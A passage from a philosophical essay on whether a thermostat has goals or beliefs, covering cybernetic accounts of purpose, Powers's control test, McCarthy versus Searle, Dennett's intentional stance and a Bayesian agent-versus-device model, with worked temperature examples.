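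According to Nahas, they also conceded in their reply that passive behaviour can be purposeful, such as the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. This would let the bare wall unit count as purposeful, but it removes the condition that had excluded a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, whose energy comes entirely from whoever displaced it. Taylor's rejoinder instead narrowed the idea of purpose by explaining it in terms of belief and desire, including tacit beliefs such as a man's belief that his chair will hold him. On that account, a thermostat has a purpose only if it has something like beliefs and desires.

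### Seeking what does not exist

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a different difficulty, known as the problem of the missing goal-object. The 1943 paper requires signals from the goal, but people and animals look for things that are not there. A cat can wait at an empty mousehole, and no signal from a mouse can explain why the cat stays. The absent mouse also cannot be the "other object" with which the cat is to reach a correlation.

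A missing goal is normal for a thermostat. When the house is at 55°F and the dial is set to 65°F, there may be no 65°F air anywhere in the house. The signal that turns on the furnace comes from air at the wrong temperature. On a very cold night, the controller in the previous section's example room may even run its heater at full power toward a temperature the heater cannot reach.

The objection refutes the formula about signals from the goal but not the one about error, because an error requires only a reading and a stored target. Defining purpose by error still leaves the question of where the target is. If it is a setting on a dial, an observer must look inside the system to find it, which the 1943 method had ruled out. If it exists only in the observer's interpretation, Taylor's suspicion applies again.

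### Persistence, plasticity and the ball in the bowl

Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950, R. B. Braithwaite in 1953 and Ernest Nagel from 1961 tried to define goal-directedness by patterns of behaviour that do not require the goal to exist already. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* gives Nagel's version of the two standard signs, plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic if it can reach the goal from different starting points or by different paths. It is persistent if, within limits, it adjusts to whatever threatens to prevent the goal. Nagel's standard biological example is the water content of mammalian blood, which stays at about 90 per cent because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it.

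A thermostat shows both signs, since the room returns to 20°C from 15°C or 23°C, and does so again after someone opens a window. But a marble in a bowl also rolls to the bottom from any side, and rolls back if someone flicks it away. A damped pendulum does the same. Hardly anyone thinks the marble or the pendulum has a goal, and Bedau calls the task of excluding such systems the equilibrium problem.

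Even the example room without a controller passes this test. With the heater fixed at 0.80 and the outdoor temperature at 0°C, the room returns to 20°C from any starting temperature, because a colder room loses less heat than the heater supplies and a warmer one loses more. A lasting disturbance distinguishes the cases better than a brief one. If the outdoor temperature falls to −2°C and stays there, the room with the fixed heater settles at 18°C. Under proportional control, the room temperature falls by less than a tenth of a degree, and adding integral action removes that error. The marble resembles the room with the fixed heater, since a steady sideways push keeps it part of the way up the bowl.

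Yet by this measure the marble and the proportional controller differ only in degree. The controlled room's temperature changes one twenty-sixth as much as the uncontrolled room's, and a bowl curved 26 times as sharply would reduce a marble's movement by the same factor after a small push. An observer who measures only the size of these changes cannot tell which system contains a controller.

Nagel also required the variables governing the system to be independent, or "orthogonal." Within limits, the value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others at that moment. A heating system with a thermostat meets this requirement because the laws of nature allow a room at 15°C to have its furnace on or off, and only the thermostat's wiring connects the furnace to the temperature. A marble in a bowl does not meet it, because the marble's position fixes the force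 that pushes it back.

Bedau tries several readings of the requirement and finds a counterexample to each:

- If the system needs two independent variables of any kind, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because the local temperature changes the band's length while gravity acts on the bob.
- If it needs two independent restoring forces, a steel bob swinging above a magnet qualifies.
- If those forces must also work in coordination, the requirement wrongly excludes the kidneys and muscles, each of which responds separately to the blood.
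- If the disturbance must be independent of the correction, the requirement excludes every working control system, since control consists in matching one to the other.

Nagel met the last difficulty by disregarding any balance that the system itself produces. His example was the Watt governor, whose spinning arms regulate the speed of a steam engine. If the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. Bedau replies that one can dismantle the marble's system too, because if the bowl is shattered, the marble's displacement no longer produces a matching force.

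His reply is less convincing for the thermostat. If someone cuts the wire to the furnace, the room still leaks heat and the furnace can still burn, so both variables remain and one can set each at will. By contrast, when the bowl breaks, nothing is left that could push the marble back. Nagel's requirement seems meant to pick out systems like the thermostat, in which a signal joins parts that could each work without it. Flint's retargetability test from the opening section relies on a similar feature, since one can change the target without rebuilding the furnace or the house. However, an observer can't detect either feature from the temperature's path alone, and has to intervene in the system and probably look inside it.

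Bedau instead suggests that equilibrium systems lack goals when their behaviour is of no value to anything. If a marble in a bowl served as a creature's organ of balance, the marble's behaviour would have a purpose, even though it rolled exactly as before. On this view, a thermostat has a goal because it benefits the people in the house. The suggestion explains why people hesitate to attribute goals to marbles but not to kidneys. But it also implies that a thermostat left running in an abandoned house would lose its goal, which seems odd because the device would still correct every departure from 20°C.

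### Controlling the reading

*Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989) collects papers on feedback in behaviour by William Powers, the founder of perceptual control theory. Powers held that the failure to describe control from the behaving system's own point of view was one of the blunders that delayed the cybernetic revolution in psychology. In his terms, a control system controls its input, or perception, by varying its output. A thermostat keeps its temperature reading nearly constant by switching a heater on and off as the weather changes. An observer who sees the heater going on and off naturally calls this the thing the thermostat controls, but it is the output that has to vary to keep the reading steady.

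The theory places the goal in a reference signal inside the system, which the system compares with its perception. This solves the problem of the missing goal-object, since a reference can specify something that does not exist. The theory also explains where some references come from, because in a hierarchy of controllers the output of a higher one sets the reference of a lower one. The planning controllers in the Indiana house set the reference of its wall thermostat in this way. *The Things We Do* uses cruise control to ask where references originate. The speed at which the driver pushes the "set" button becomes the goal, so the reference originates with a person outside the machine.

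Powers proposed a test for finding out what a system controls:

1. Guess which variable it controls.
2. Work out what a disturbance would do to that variable if nothing controlled it.
3. Apply the disturbance. If the variable moves as predicted, discard the guess. If it moves much less, look for an action of the system that opposes the disturbance.
4. Check that the system senses the variable. If one blocks the sensor, control should fail.

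Suppose we hypothesize that a thermostat controls the air temperature of the example room. Opening a window should cool the air, but the heater runs longer and the air hardly cools, which fits the hypothesis. The result also fits the hypothesis that the thermostat controls the temperature of its own sensor, because the open window would cool both the air and the sensor.

A candle under the wall unit separates them. Suppose the flame warms the sensor by 5 degrees and adds 0.1 kW to the room, and the thermostat has a very narrow switching band. If the heater stayed at 0.80, the candle would warm the air by about half a degree. Instead, the sensor jumps to 25°C and the heater goes off. After about three hours the air has cooled to 15°C, the sensor is back at 20°C, and the heater starts cycling again at an average of just under 0.6. The air has cooled by ten times as much as the candle alone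 would have warmed it. As with the lit fireplace in the opening section, the thermostat controls the temperature of its sensor rather than that of the air.

This answers Taylor's charge better than the 1943 paper could, because the test identifies a goal without relying on what the householder wants. The goal it identifies even conflicts with the householder's, which is warm air.

The test also handles the earlier counterexamples. The room with the fixed heater fails the third step because its temperature falls by the full 2 degrees when the outdoor temperature does. The marble fails too, provided the prediction includes gravity and the shape of the bowl. An observer who left them out would expect a flicked marble to keep rolling and would mistake its return for opposition. The result therefore depends on deciding beforehand which forces belong to the surroundings and which to the supposed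 controller. The fourth step helps, since a marble has no sensor to block, but it too requires knowing how the system works.

### Goal-directed systems that are not agents

Most of these writers tried to exclude the marble from the class of goal-directed systems. *Agency as Internal Control*, by Babcock and McShea, includes such systems and draws the line for agency elsewhere. On their account, which they call field theory, a goal-directed system is a small thing inside a larger field that guides it. It shows persistence and plasticity because the field directs it wherever it strays. A dung beetle, for example, uses the polarised light of the sky to walk away from the dung pile in a straight line. When experimenters fitted beetles with head shields that hid the sky, the beetles could not find their way. A rock falling down a well is also goal-directed, though minimally, with gravity as the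 field.

On this view, agents are only a subset of goal-directed systems. A swimmer carried out to sea by a rip current moves in a goal-directed way, but the field guiding her is outside her. When another swimmer heads out to escape noisy children, states of her own brain direct her muscles. Agency requires that the guiding field and the thing it guides both lie inside the system, and it increases with the number and depth of such nested levels. A bacterium has a little agency, a beetle more and a human much more. Babcock and McShea do not require an agent to be made of living matter, and they grant some agency to a hurricane, whose rotating winds direct its eye.

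They do not discuss thermostats, but under the theory, a thermostat's agency depends on where one draws the boundary. The wall unit's guiding field is the surrounding air, which is outside the unit, so the unit is goal-directed but has next to no agency, like the rock. The heated house as a whole contains both the air and the sensor, so it directs one of its own parts, much as the hurricane does, and has some agency. Anyone who finds that result absurd has a reason to doubt that nesting is enough for agency.

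The setpoint is a harder problem for the theory. Babcock and McShea argue that the beetle's internal mechanisms cannot direct it, because only the light carries information about which way to go. But two thermostats in the same 65°F air, one set to 60 and the other to 70, will behave differently. The field supplies the same temperature to both, so the difference comes from the targets set on their dials.

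They also accept the odd consequence that a bacterium wandering outside any food gradient has more agency than one following a gradient to food, because nothing outside it directs its path. Most other accounts treat successfully pursuing food as a sign of agency, so field theory may be measuring independence from the surroundings instead.

Powers's test gives a definite meaning to the claim that a thermostat acts towards a goal, without requiring consciousness or causes from the future. Babcock and McShea deny that acting towards a goal makes something an agent, because the guidance may come from outside. Nahas argues that a goal must belong to some agent, and that a machine's purpose comes from the people who make and use it, whereas organisms have purposes of their own. If he is right, we need a definition of agency before we can say that a thermostat has a goal, and feedback cannot supply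 it.

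## Whether a thermostat has beliefs

Taylor's account of purpose raises the question of whether a thermostat can have beliefs. McCarthy (1979) argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that a simple thermostat can have three beliefs. He wanted computer programs to reason about what people and other machines know. A program that plans trips, for example, would have to treat travel agents and airline reservation computers as knowing things. He therefore needed an account of belief that covered machines, and the thermostat was the simplest case to try it on.

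### Legitimate and useful ascriptions

McCarthy considers it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair it. He considers ascribing beliefs to simple thermostats legitimate but unnecessary for studying them, because people can understand how they work without it. He says he makes the claim partly to provoke those who think that attributing beliefs to machines is mere sloppiness.

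How useful it is to ascribe beliefs to a machine depends on what the observer already knows. If a computer's operating system will not run a user's program, the user might guess that the system believes he has used up his quota, or that his program has just run. He can often test these guesses while knowing little about the system's code. An engineer who can see a thermostat's whole mechanism gains nothing comparable from ascribing beliefs to it. Dennett had given similar reasons for ascribing beliefs to machines, but McCarthy wanted criteria for deciding which beliefs a particular machine has.

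The test for legitimacy is harder to apply because "the same information" could mean either some or all of what the ascription conveys about a person. A person who believes that the room is too cold can be expected to turn up the heat, put on a coat, complain, or mention it the next day, while a thermostat with that belief can be expected only to signal for heat. The thermostat therefore passes the test only if sharing some of the information is enough.

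McCarthy avoids the stricter reading by ascribing mental qualities one at a time, and he declines to answer the objection that a thermostat has no beliefs unless it also does X. This is reasonable when X is putting on a coat, since a paralysed person who cannot do so can still believe that a room is too cold. It is less reasonable if X is part of what makes a state a belief.

### A definition that judges other definitions

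Philosophers often define beliefs by the behaviour they produce. McCarthy objects that a mental quality may produce no behaviour, as when politeness stops someone from saying what he thinks. He therefore defines belief through the states of the machine. Write B(s, p) for the claim that the machine believes the sentence p when it is in state s. For a thermostat with a setpoint of 20°C and a margin of one degree, his assignment looks like this:

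| Reading | Ascribed belief | Message to the furnace |
|---|---|---|
| 19°C or below | "The room is too cold" | turn on |
| between 19°C and 21°C | "The room is OK" | none |
| 21°C or above | "The room is too hot" | turn off |

He also ascribes to the thermostat the goal "The room should be OK". He ascribes no other beliefs to it, so it has none about the weather, the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on.

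We can draw up such a table for any machine whose structure we know, but a table for thermostats doesn't cover dogs or computers. McCarthy thinks that no single formula could assign beliefs to every machine in every world. His general definition is a second-order predicate, β(W, M, B), which is true when B is a good assignment of beliefs for machine M in world W. It is second-order because it applies to B, which is itself a predicate. A good assignment agrees with our ideas of what the machine would believe, though those beliefs may be false. The beliefs are expressed as sentences in a language that the observer chooses, and the machine need not contain anything that resembles those sentences.

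### The criteria applied to three beliefs

McCarthy lists seven criteria for a good assignment of beliefs. The two about what a machine asserts and what it believes about itself hardly apply to the thermostat, because it issues only commands and has no beliefs about its beliefs. The other five are consequences, reasonable change, consistency, rational action and economy.

A good assignment of beliefs should include their obvious consequences. "The room is too cold" implies "The room is not too hot", which is missing from the table. One can either add that sentence or restrict the language to the three sentences and the goal, which leaves no obvious consequences to add. The thermostat then meets the criterion trivially because, as McCarthy notes, it does no reasoning.

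Beliefs should also change reasonably. New ones should follow from old ones, arrive as messages or come from observation, and the whole set should not change too fast. All three of the thermostat's beliefs come from its sensor. In the example room, where a heating cycle lasts about five hours, the ascribed belief is "OK" nearly all the time and changes to "too cold" or "too hot" only briefly, when the furnace switches on or off.

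McCarthy's assignment of beliefs to the thermostat is consistent because it ascribes only one of the three beliefs at a time. McCarthy instead explains the consistency by saying that the three beliefs are independent of one another, but that cannot be quite right, because a room cannot be both too cold and too hot.

The criterion of rational action requires the machine to do what it believes will achieve its goals. Calling for heat in a cold room serves the goal, but the assignment leaves out the belief that heat from the furnace will warm the room. A person with a thermometer and a switch would have that belief. If someone replaced the furnace with a cooler, the person could notice and stop switching it on, while the thermostat would keep calling for "heat" as the room got colder. One could add the missing belief to every row of the table, but nothing in the thermostat would change it.

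By the criterion of economy, the best assignment uses the fewest beliefs and the fewest changes of belief to account for what the machine does. If one assignment ascribes everything another does and more, but accounts for no more outputs or changes of state, the smaller one is better. Under this rule, a stone has no beliefs. It could be assigned a constant belief that it is lying in the right place, but the stone never changes or does anything, so the belief would account for nothing. By contrast, if "too cold" is deleted from the thermostat's table, the assignment no longer accounts for the thermostat's signal at 19°C.

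The same rule seems to exclude the belief "The room is OK". The thermostat sends no message between 19°C and 21°C, so "too cold" and "too hot" account for all its messages. One might still keep the belief because it makes the thermostat's inactivity rational when its goal has been met. McCarthy does not explain how to weigh rationality against economy, and he thinks the criteria should stay rather vague.

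The marble in a bowl is harder to exclude on grounds of economy than the stone, because the marble moves. One could ascribe to it the belief that it is too far to the left and the goal of being at the bottom. The requirement that beliefs come from observation is more helpful here, because the marble has no input separate from the force that moves it. In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) claimed without proof that objects that neither design nor natural selection produced almost never have a non-trivial interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals.

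### The stuck valve, the cut wires and the class of thermostats

McCarthy gives an example from his own house of how such talk can guide a repair. Thermostats upstairs and downstairs controlled the flow of hot water to each floor, and another kept the central water supply hot. When the upstairs became too hot, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither explanation was right. A controller had "tried" to shut off the water but "couldn't" because a valve was stuck.

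Until the valve was repaired, the household turned the whole system off, let the house cool, and then let both floors warm up together. The control system was physically able to do the same, but McCarthy saw no reason to ascribe to it the knowledge that the valve had failed. A more advanced system would know whether its actions had succeeded and adapt when they failed.

He also considers a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. It can no longer control anything, but he would still say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because this could help a repairman find the fault. If the sensor still registers the cold, the fault must be somewhere after it. On his account, a thermostat can have a belief that it cannot act on, like a person whose telephone line is down.

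McCarthy thinks that ascribing beliefs to thermostats is more useful when one considers the whole class of them. One thermostat may sense the temperature with a bending metal strip and another with an electronic component, so describing the first mechanism does little to explain the second. The three beliefs and the goal fit both. By his economy criterion, an assignment that covers a family of machines is better than one that covers a single machine.

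But the terms "setpoint", "reading" and "error signal" apply to the same family without mentioning belief. The argument from the class therefore supports describing thermostats abstractly, but does not show that the description has to be mental. Mental vocabulary does have the advantage of being familiar. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), McCarthy quotes electric blanket instructions warning that a control placed on a radiator will "think" the entire room is hot and leave the bed too cold. He thought the manufacturer was probably right to expect this wording to help some users.

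### Searle's objection

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, attacked what he called strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states. He took McCarthy's remark about thermostats as a sign that the view had gone wrong. His objection has four premises:

1. A science of the mind must distinguish systems that have minds from systems that do not.
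2. The difference must lie in the systems themselves. If it depended on the observer, anyone could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds.
3. If a thermostat has beliefs in the same literal sense as people do, so do most of the other machines in the room, such as the telephone, the adding machine and the light switch.
4. In that case the mind is everywhere, and the theory cannot explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers.

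Searle holds that a theory that attributes beliefs to thermostats is no longer about the subject it was meant to explain. He also asserts, expressly without argument, that the study of the mind begins with the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies this is false. He treats everyday talk of thermostats perceiving things as metaphorical, and says the metaphor comes naturally because tools are extensions of our purposes.

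McCarthy answered the third premise in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) by denying that telephones, light switches and calculators have beliefs. In his view, one may usefully ascribe beliefs to a system only when someone's knowledge about it is best expressed that way, which is sometimes true of thermostats. He therefore limits the spread of beliefs by a test of usefulness. By the 1979 criteria, one could perhaps ascribe to a light switch the belief that somebody wants light, but doing so would help nobody. Whether an ascription helps depends on what the observer knows, and Searle's second premise rules out this dependence on an observer.

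McCarthy can reply to the second premise that observers cannot ascribe beliefs however they like. He compares finding the right ascription to solving a cryptogram. A codebreaker can almost never prove that a solution is the only one, but hardly ever finds two different solutions that both make sense. According to McCarthy's notes on Searle (1986), simple substitution ciphers have a unique solution once they reach around 20 letters. An observer would have the same difficulty finding two quite different sets of beliefs that both make sense of a robot's complex behaviour.

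The argument is persuasive for the robot but weak for the thermostat, which, like a very short cryptogram, can be read in more than one way. One can replace "The room is too cold" with "My sensor is too cold" or "The furnace should be on" and still predict every message. McCarthy describes another assignment, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and finds it unclear which is better. This is a problem for him because his own rule says that a system believes a sentence only if all reasonably good assignments agree on it. If the good assignments for a thermostat agree on no sentence, it has no definite beliefs.

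McCarthy has a better answer to the fourth premise, which applies the degenerate-agent answer to belief. He wrote to Searle that ascribing beliefs to thermostats is like including 0 and 1 in the number system, even though nobody would need numbers if they dealt only with empty sets and sets of one member. In the 1983 article, he compared the thermostat to one and a stone to zero. A theory that includes these limiting cases can still explain how people differ from thermostats, for example by their ability to reason and to have beliefs about their own beliefs. The science of the mind therefore still has something to study even if the thermostat has a belief.

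When Searle asserts that thermostats plainly lack beliefs, he is reporting how most people would classify them, but a successful theory might give reasons to revise that classification. Some of the features he lists for real beliefs, such as the possibility of being nervous or superstitious, seem to go beyond what belief requires. Propositional content and direction of fit are harder to dismiss. A belief has propositional content because it represents something as being so. Its direction of fit means that if the belief and the world do not match, the belief is what needs correcting, so anything that has beliefs must be able to be wrong.

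### Wrong or merely broken

A thermostat can fail to keep a room at 20°C in several ways, and only some of them look like false belief:

| Case | Ascribed belief | True of the room? | Does every part work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wires cut in a cold room | "too cold" | yes | no |
| Valve stuck open in a hot room | "too hot" | yes | no |
| Faulty thermometer reads 25°C in a 20°C room | "too hot" | no | no |
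| Candle warms the sensor to 25°C in a 20°C room | "too hot" | no | yes |

In his reply to Searle, McCarthy imagined telling a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot". This case is important because the thermostat is working perfectly, yet if its belief is about the room, the belief is false. The same is true of a radiator control covered by a blanket.

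But the belief may be about the thermostat's own sensor rather than the room. Powers's test indicated that the thermostat controls the temperature of its sensor, and the candle does make the sensor too hot. If the ascribed belief is "My sensor is too hot", it is true. A candle, fireplace or draught could then never make the thermostat wrong, because each affects it only by changing the sensor's temperature. Only a fault could make it wrong, so there would be no difference between error and malfunction.

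For the candle to cause an error, something has to make the thermostat's belief about the room rather than its own warmth. The purposes of the designer and the householder could do this, but then, as Searle held, the thermostat's capacity for error comes from them. Convenience to the observer does not determine what the belief is about, since a child who knows that the thermostat responds to its own warmth can predict the candle's effect as well as someone who credits it with a belief about the room. The philosopher Fred Dretske appealed instead to functions that a system acquires through its own learning, but an ordinary thermostat does not learn.

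The wording of the belief raises a similar problem. A person who believes that the room is too cold can also think that the soup is too cold, that the room was too cold yesterday, or that it is cold but not too cold for sleeping. The thermostat cannot recombine "room", "too" and "cold" like this. McCarthy accepts this. He holds that the thermostat need not understand the concept "too cold", because the sentence's internal structure belongs to our language, not the thermostat's. He requires only that the sentence as a whole match a state of the thermostat. Yet without that internal structure, nothing in the thermostat makes "The room is too cold" a better description of its state than "My sensor is too cold".

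A more elaborate controller provides a basis for the distinction. The controller with the Kalman filter in the example room predicts the temperature from an equation before it takes each reading. The designer could add a rule to ignore any reading more than two degrees from the prediction. Then, when the candle raises the reading from 20°C to 25°C, the controller ignores it and keeps the heater at 0.80. If someone then opens a window and the air cools to 18.5°C, the sensor, still over the candle, is at 23.5°C, while the controller's estimate remains 20°C.

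That estimate is false of both the room and the sensor, although every part of the controller works as its designer intended. One could still call it a correct record of what the equation predicts, but the controller revises the prediction when it gets a usable reading. Once someone puts out the candle and the sensor cools to 18.5°C, the reading is close enough to the estimate for the controller to use, and the filter's weight of 0.2 moves the estimate to 19.7°C. Later readings move it further towards the air temperature. The on-off thermostat has no second estimate that could conflict with its reading.

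## The intentional stance and the simplest system it fits

McCarthy worked out what a thermostat believes by going through its states one by one. Dennett starts from prediction instead. In his view, a system has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict much of its behaviour by treating it as having them. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares this strategy, the intentional stance, with two others.

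### Three ways to predict a system

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts a system's behavior from its materials and the laws of physics. Predicting when a thermostat will turn on the heat this way requires working out how fast the room is cooling, how far the metal strip in the sensor bends per degree, and when the strip closes the contact. Dennett accepts that this method works in principle for any system, but it usually takes far too much calculation.

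Someone who takes the design stance assumes a system will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its setting, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Similarly, a householder who sets a thermostat to 20°C expects heat whenever the room gets colder than that. These predictions fail when the device breaks or conditions are too strange. To predict what an alarm clock full of liquid helium will do, one has to use physics.

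Borgo, Garbacz and Vermaas (2010) show that the design stance has two versions, one of which also requires taking the intentional stance towards a designer. On that version, saying that a thermostat's job is to keep the room warm partly means saying what its designer wanted. Taylor suspected that this was true of all talk about the purposes of machines.

The intentional stance has its own procedure:

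1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose. As a rule, this means every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will do what serves those wants, given those beliefs.

The intentional stance treats a thermostat set to 20°C as wanting the room at that temperature. If its sensor indicates that the room is at 18°C, the stance predicts that it will call for heat. Dennett applies this strategy to people, clams, chess computers and even lightning. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. One can therefore protect a water pump by giving the lightning a better, more obvious path.

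### The lectern and the Martians

If the intentional strategy works on lightning, it may work on everything. Dennett notes that one could say the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

Dennett disqualifies the lectern because attributing beliefs and desires to it does not improve anyone's predictions. People already knew that it would do nothing, and they chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Others would fit equally well, such as a desire to be in Paris and a belief that it is already there.

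The thermostat is a less clear case. The stance can help a householder predict when the heat will come on, but as McCarthy noted, anyone who understands the mechanism can do without it. This suggests the objection that if the stance only makes up for ignorance, then whether something has beliefs depends on who is looking. The philosopher Robert Nozick pressed this objection by imagining superintelligent Martians who understand people as fully as engineers understand thermostats. They could predict the stock market particle by particle, without treating anyone as having beliefs.

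Dennett replies that these Martians would miss an objective pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they could predict every movement of his fingers without seeing that countless other finger movements, or another broker's, would have had the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but its success does not depend on their choice.

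### Adding senses, goals and means

Dennett calls the thermostat about as degenerate a case of an intentional system as could hold our attention for more than a moment. At first he grants it about half a dozen beliefs, among them that the room is too cold and that the boiler is off. He then withdraws most of these, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. We can say only that it believes some A is too F, and that to change this it should do K. With a float and a valve attached, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank, so its state is about a particular boiler only because someone has connected it to that boiler.

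He then imagines improving the device. He gives it an eye that can recognise huddled, shivering people, and an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is. He adds some knowledge of geography, so that it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December. He also gives it more tasks, such as choosing the fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping.

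Each addition makes it harder to give the device another job. The original thermostat could run the water tank without any internal change, but the improved one would still check for shivering people and order fuel. With enough additions, its internal states would suit hardly any surroundings except a heated house. Dennett thinks the device then has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. In practice only one interpretation of its states would be left, though he adds that others always remain possible in principle.

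The controllers in the example room show a small part of this effect. An on-off switch could manage almost any leaky tank, but a predictive controller with a fixed model of the room would plan badly for a tank that drained twice as fast.

Dennett writes that "there is no magic moment" in the series of steps from a simple thermostat to a system that really represents the world around it. He thinks the differences are of degree, but so great that we learn very little about how a person works inside from understanding a thermostat.

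The series illustrates this claim but doesn't prove it, because a gradual change can still cross a sharp threshold, as when water warmed one degree at a time boils at a definite temperature. Dennett mentions that the improved device's states begin to serve as premises for further reasoning, and someone who thinks belief requires inference could draw the line there.

### Patterns that are there whether or not anyone sees them

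In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used a test based on data compression to answer the objection that the pattern is only in the observer's mind. He printed images of ten rows of ninety dots, in which blocks of ten black dots alternated with blocks of ten white ones, and added varying amounts of random noise. Listing an image dot by dot takes 900 bits. When there is little noise, describing the stripes and then listing the wrong dots saves most of those bits. As the noise increases, the list of wrong dots grows until the description is no shorter than the full listing.

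Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full listing, whether or not anyone can find it. Observers therefore cannot create a pattern by deciding to see it. Calling an image "F" does not count as a one-letter description, because a general naming system needs a name for each of the 2⁹⁰⁰ possible images, and most of those names would be about as long as the listing.

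His example of an intentional pattern comes from the Game of Life, a computer simulation on a grid. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. In principle, one could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. A person who knew how to read it could predict its next move by looking for a good move, instead of calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. This saves an enormous amount of work, but the prediction is sometimes wrong because the program may play badly or stray cells may damage the computer.

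Two patterns in the same data can both be real. Suppose two people bet on what a third will do, each using a different account of her beliefs. They may disagree about important cases and still both make money in the long run. Dennett holds that there may then be no further fact that settles what she really believes. Some interpretations are still worse than others, and he points out that nobody has got rich by betting on astrology.

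A thermostat's behaviour passes the compression test. Listing whether the heater was on in each minute of an eight-hour night takes 480 bits, but anyone with the temperature readings can reproduce the whole list from the rule "on at 19°C, off at 21°C". Suñé and Martínez define real patterns by a measure that suits this case: conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one set of data from another.

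But the rule that compresses the record does not include beliefs or desires. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, requires more than compression. He thinks an intentional explanation is justified when it unifies behaviour that no single mechanism explains. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many signals, and these cases probably share no chemistry that distinguishes them from its other behaviour. An ordinary thermostat fails this condition because one mechanism explains everything it does. Dennett's improved thermostat might meet it, because buying fuel and sealing a window have little in common except their purpose.

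### Agents and devices as rival hypotheses

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between stances into a calculation. They leave out the design stance and compare two kinds of description. A device description gives the rule from inputs to outputs directly. An agent description gives a function to optimise, and one derives the outputs by finding the actions that would optimise it.

To apply the method, one lists possible devices and possible goals and gives each a weight. Let M_d be the weighted average of the probabilities that the devices give to the observed outputs, and let M_g be the same average for the agents. If both kinds of description start with a probability of one half, Bayes' rule gives:

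P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

A long list of possible devices spreads its weight thinly. Each device then contributes little, even if it fits the behaviour perfectly.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves through a maze of square cells containing a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. The list of agents covered four goals, one for each balloon, and allowed for some wrong moves. A device's move depended on its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. With 24 possible situations and four possible moves in each, there are 4²⁴ deterministic devices, on the order of 10¹⁴.

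The experimenters chose the paths themselves. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of M_d and M_g, so a lower score means a better explanation.

| Path of the triangle | Score as device | Score as agent | Favoured description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
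| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Random moves, for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

Each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the straight path favours the agent description by more than 900 to 1. The indirect route to the blue balloon still looks like an agent's, because few devices would reach the balloon at all.

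Two of the results show how much the classification depends on the lists. The path that changes direction counts as an agent's only because the researchers allowed goals to change along the way. Without that allowance, its agent score was 92.1, worse than its device score. Neither description explains the random path well, but the method has no third option, so it assigns the path a 0.92 probability of being a device's.

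*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), which attempts such measurements in more complex environments, notes that Orseau and colleagues used only small gridworlds.

### Why the thermostat is on a knife edge

These experiments did not include a thermostat, but Orseau and colleagues informally discuss one as a case between a stone and a go program. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" does not explain its parabolic path, so physics does better. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, is at the other extreme. The network can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would mostly be a huge list of numerical weights, while "it wants to win at go" takes a few words.

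According to Orseau and colleagues, Dennett described the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. They consider it a borderline case of agency because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" describes it about as simply as "keep the temperature close to the setting".

A small calculation illustrates how sharp that edge is. Suppose a thermostat can receive n different readings, one degree apart, and outputs "on" or "off" for each. For simplicity, it has no switching band or memory.

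- A device is a table with an answer for each reading. There are 2ⁿ tables, each with weight 1/2ⁿ.
- An agent wants the room at one of the n temperatures, so it turns the heater on below that temperature and off otherwise. There are n such goals, each with weight 1/n.

Suppose an observer has seen the answer to every reading, and the answers fit one of the setpoints without error. One table and one goal fit them, so M_d is 1/2ⁿ and M_g is 1/n:

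P(agent) = 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + n)

With three readings this is 8/11, or about 0.73. With ten it is 0.99, and with twenty it is 0.99998.

The probability is so high because hardly anyone who knew about thermostats would take most of the twenty-reading tables seriously. Some call for heat at 12°C and 14°C but not at 13°C. If the only devices on the list are the n simple threshold rules, such as "on below 20°C", then M_d is also 1/n and the probability returns to one half, however many readings there are. If half the devices' weight goes to the tables and half to the threshold rules, the probability of the agent description is about 0.67 with twenty readings. The thermostat behaves the same way in all these cases, and only the observer's list of devices differs.

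### The choice of language, accidents and small repertoires

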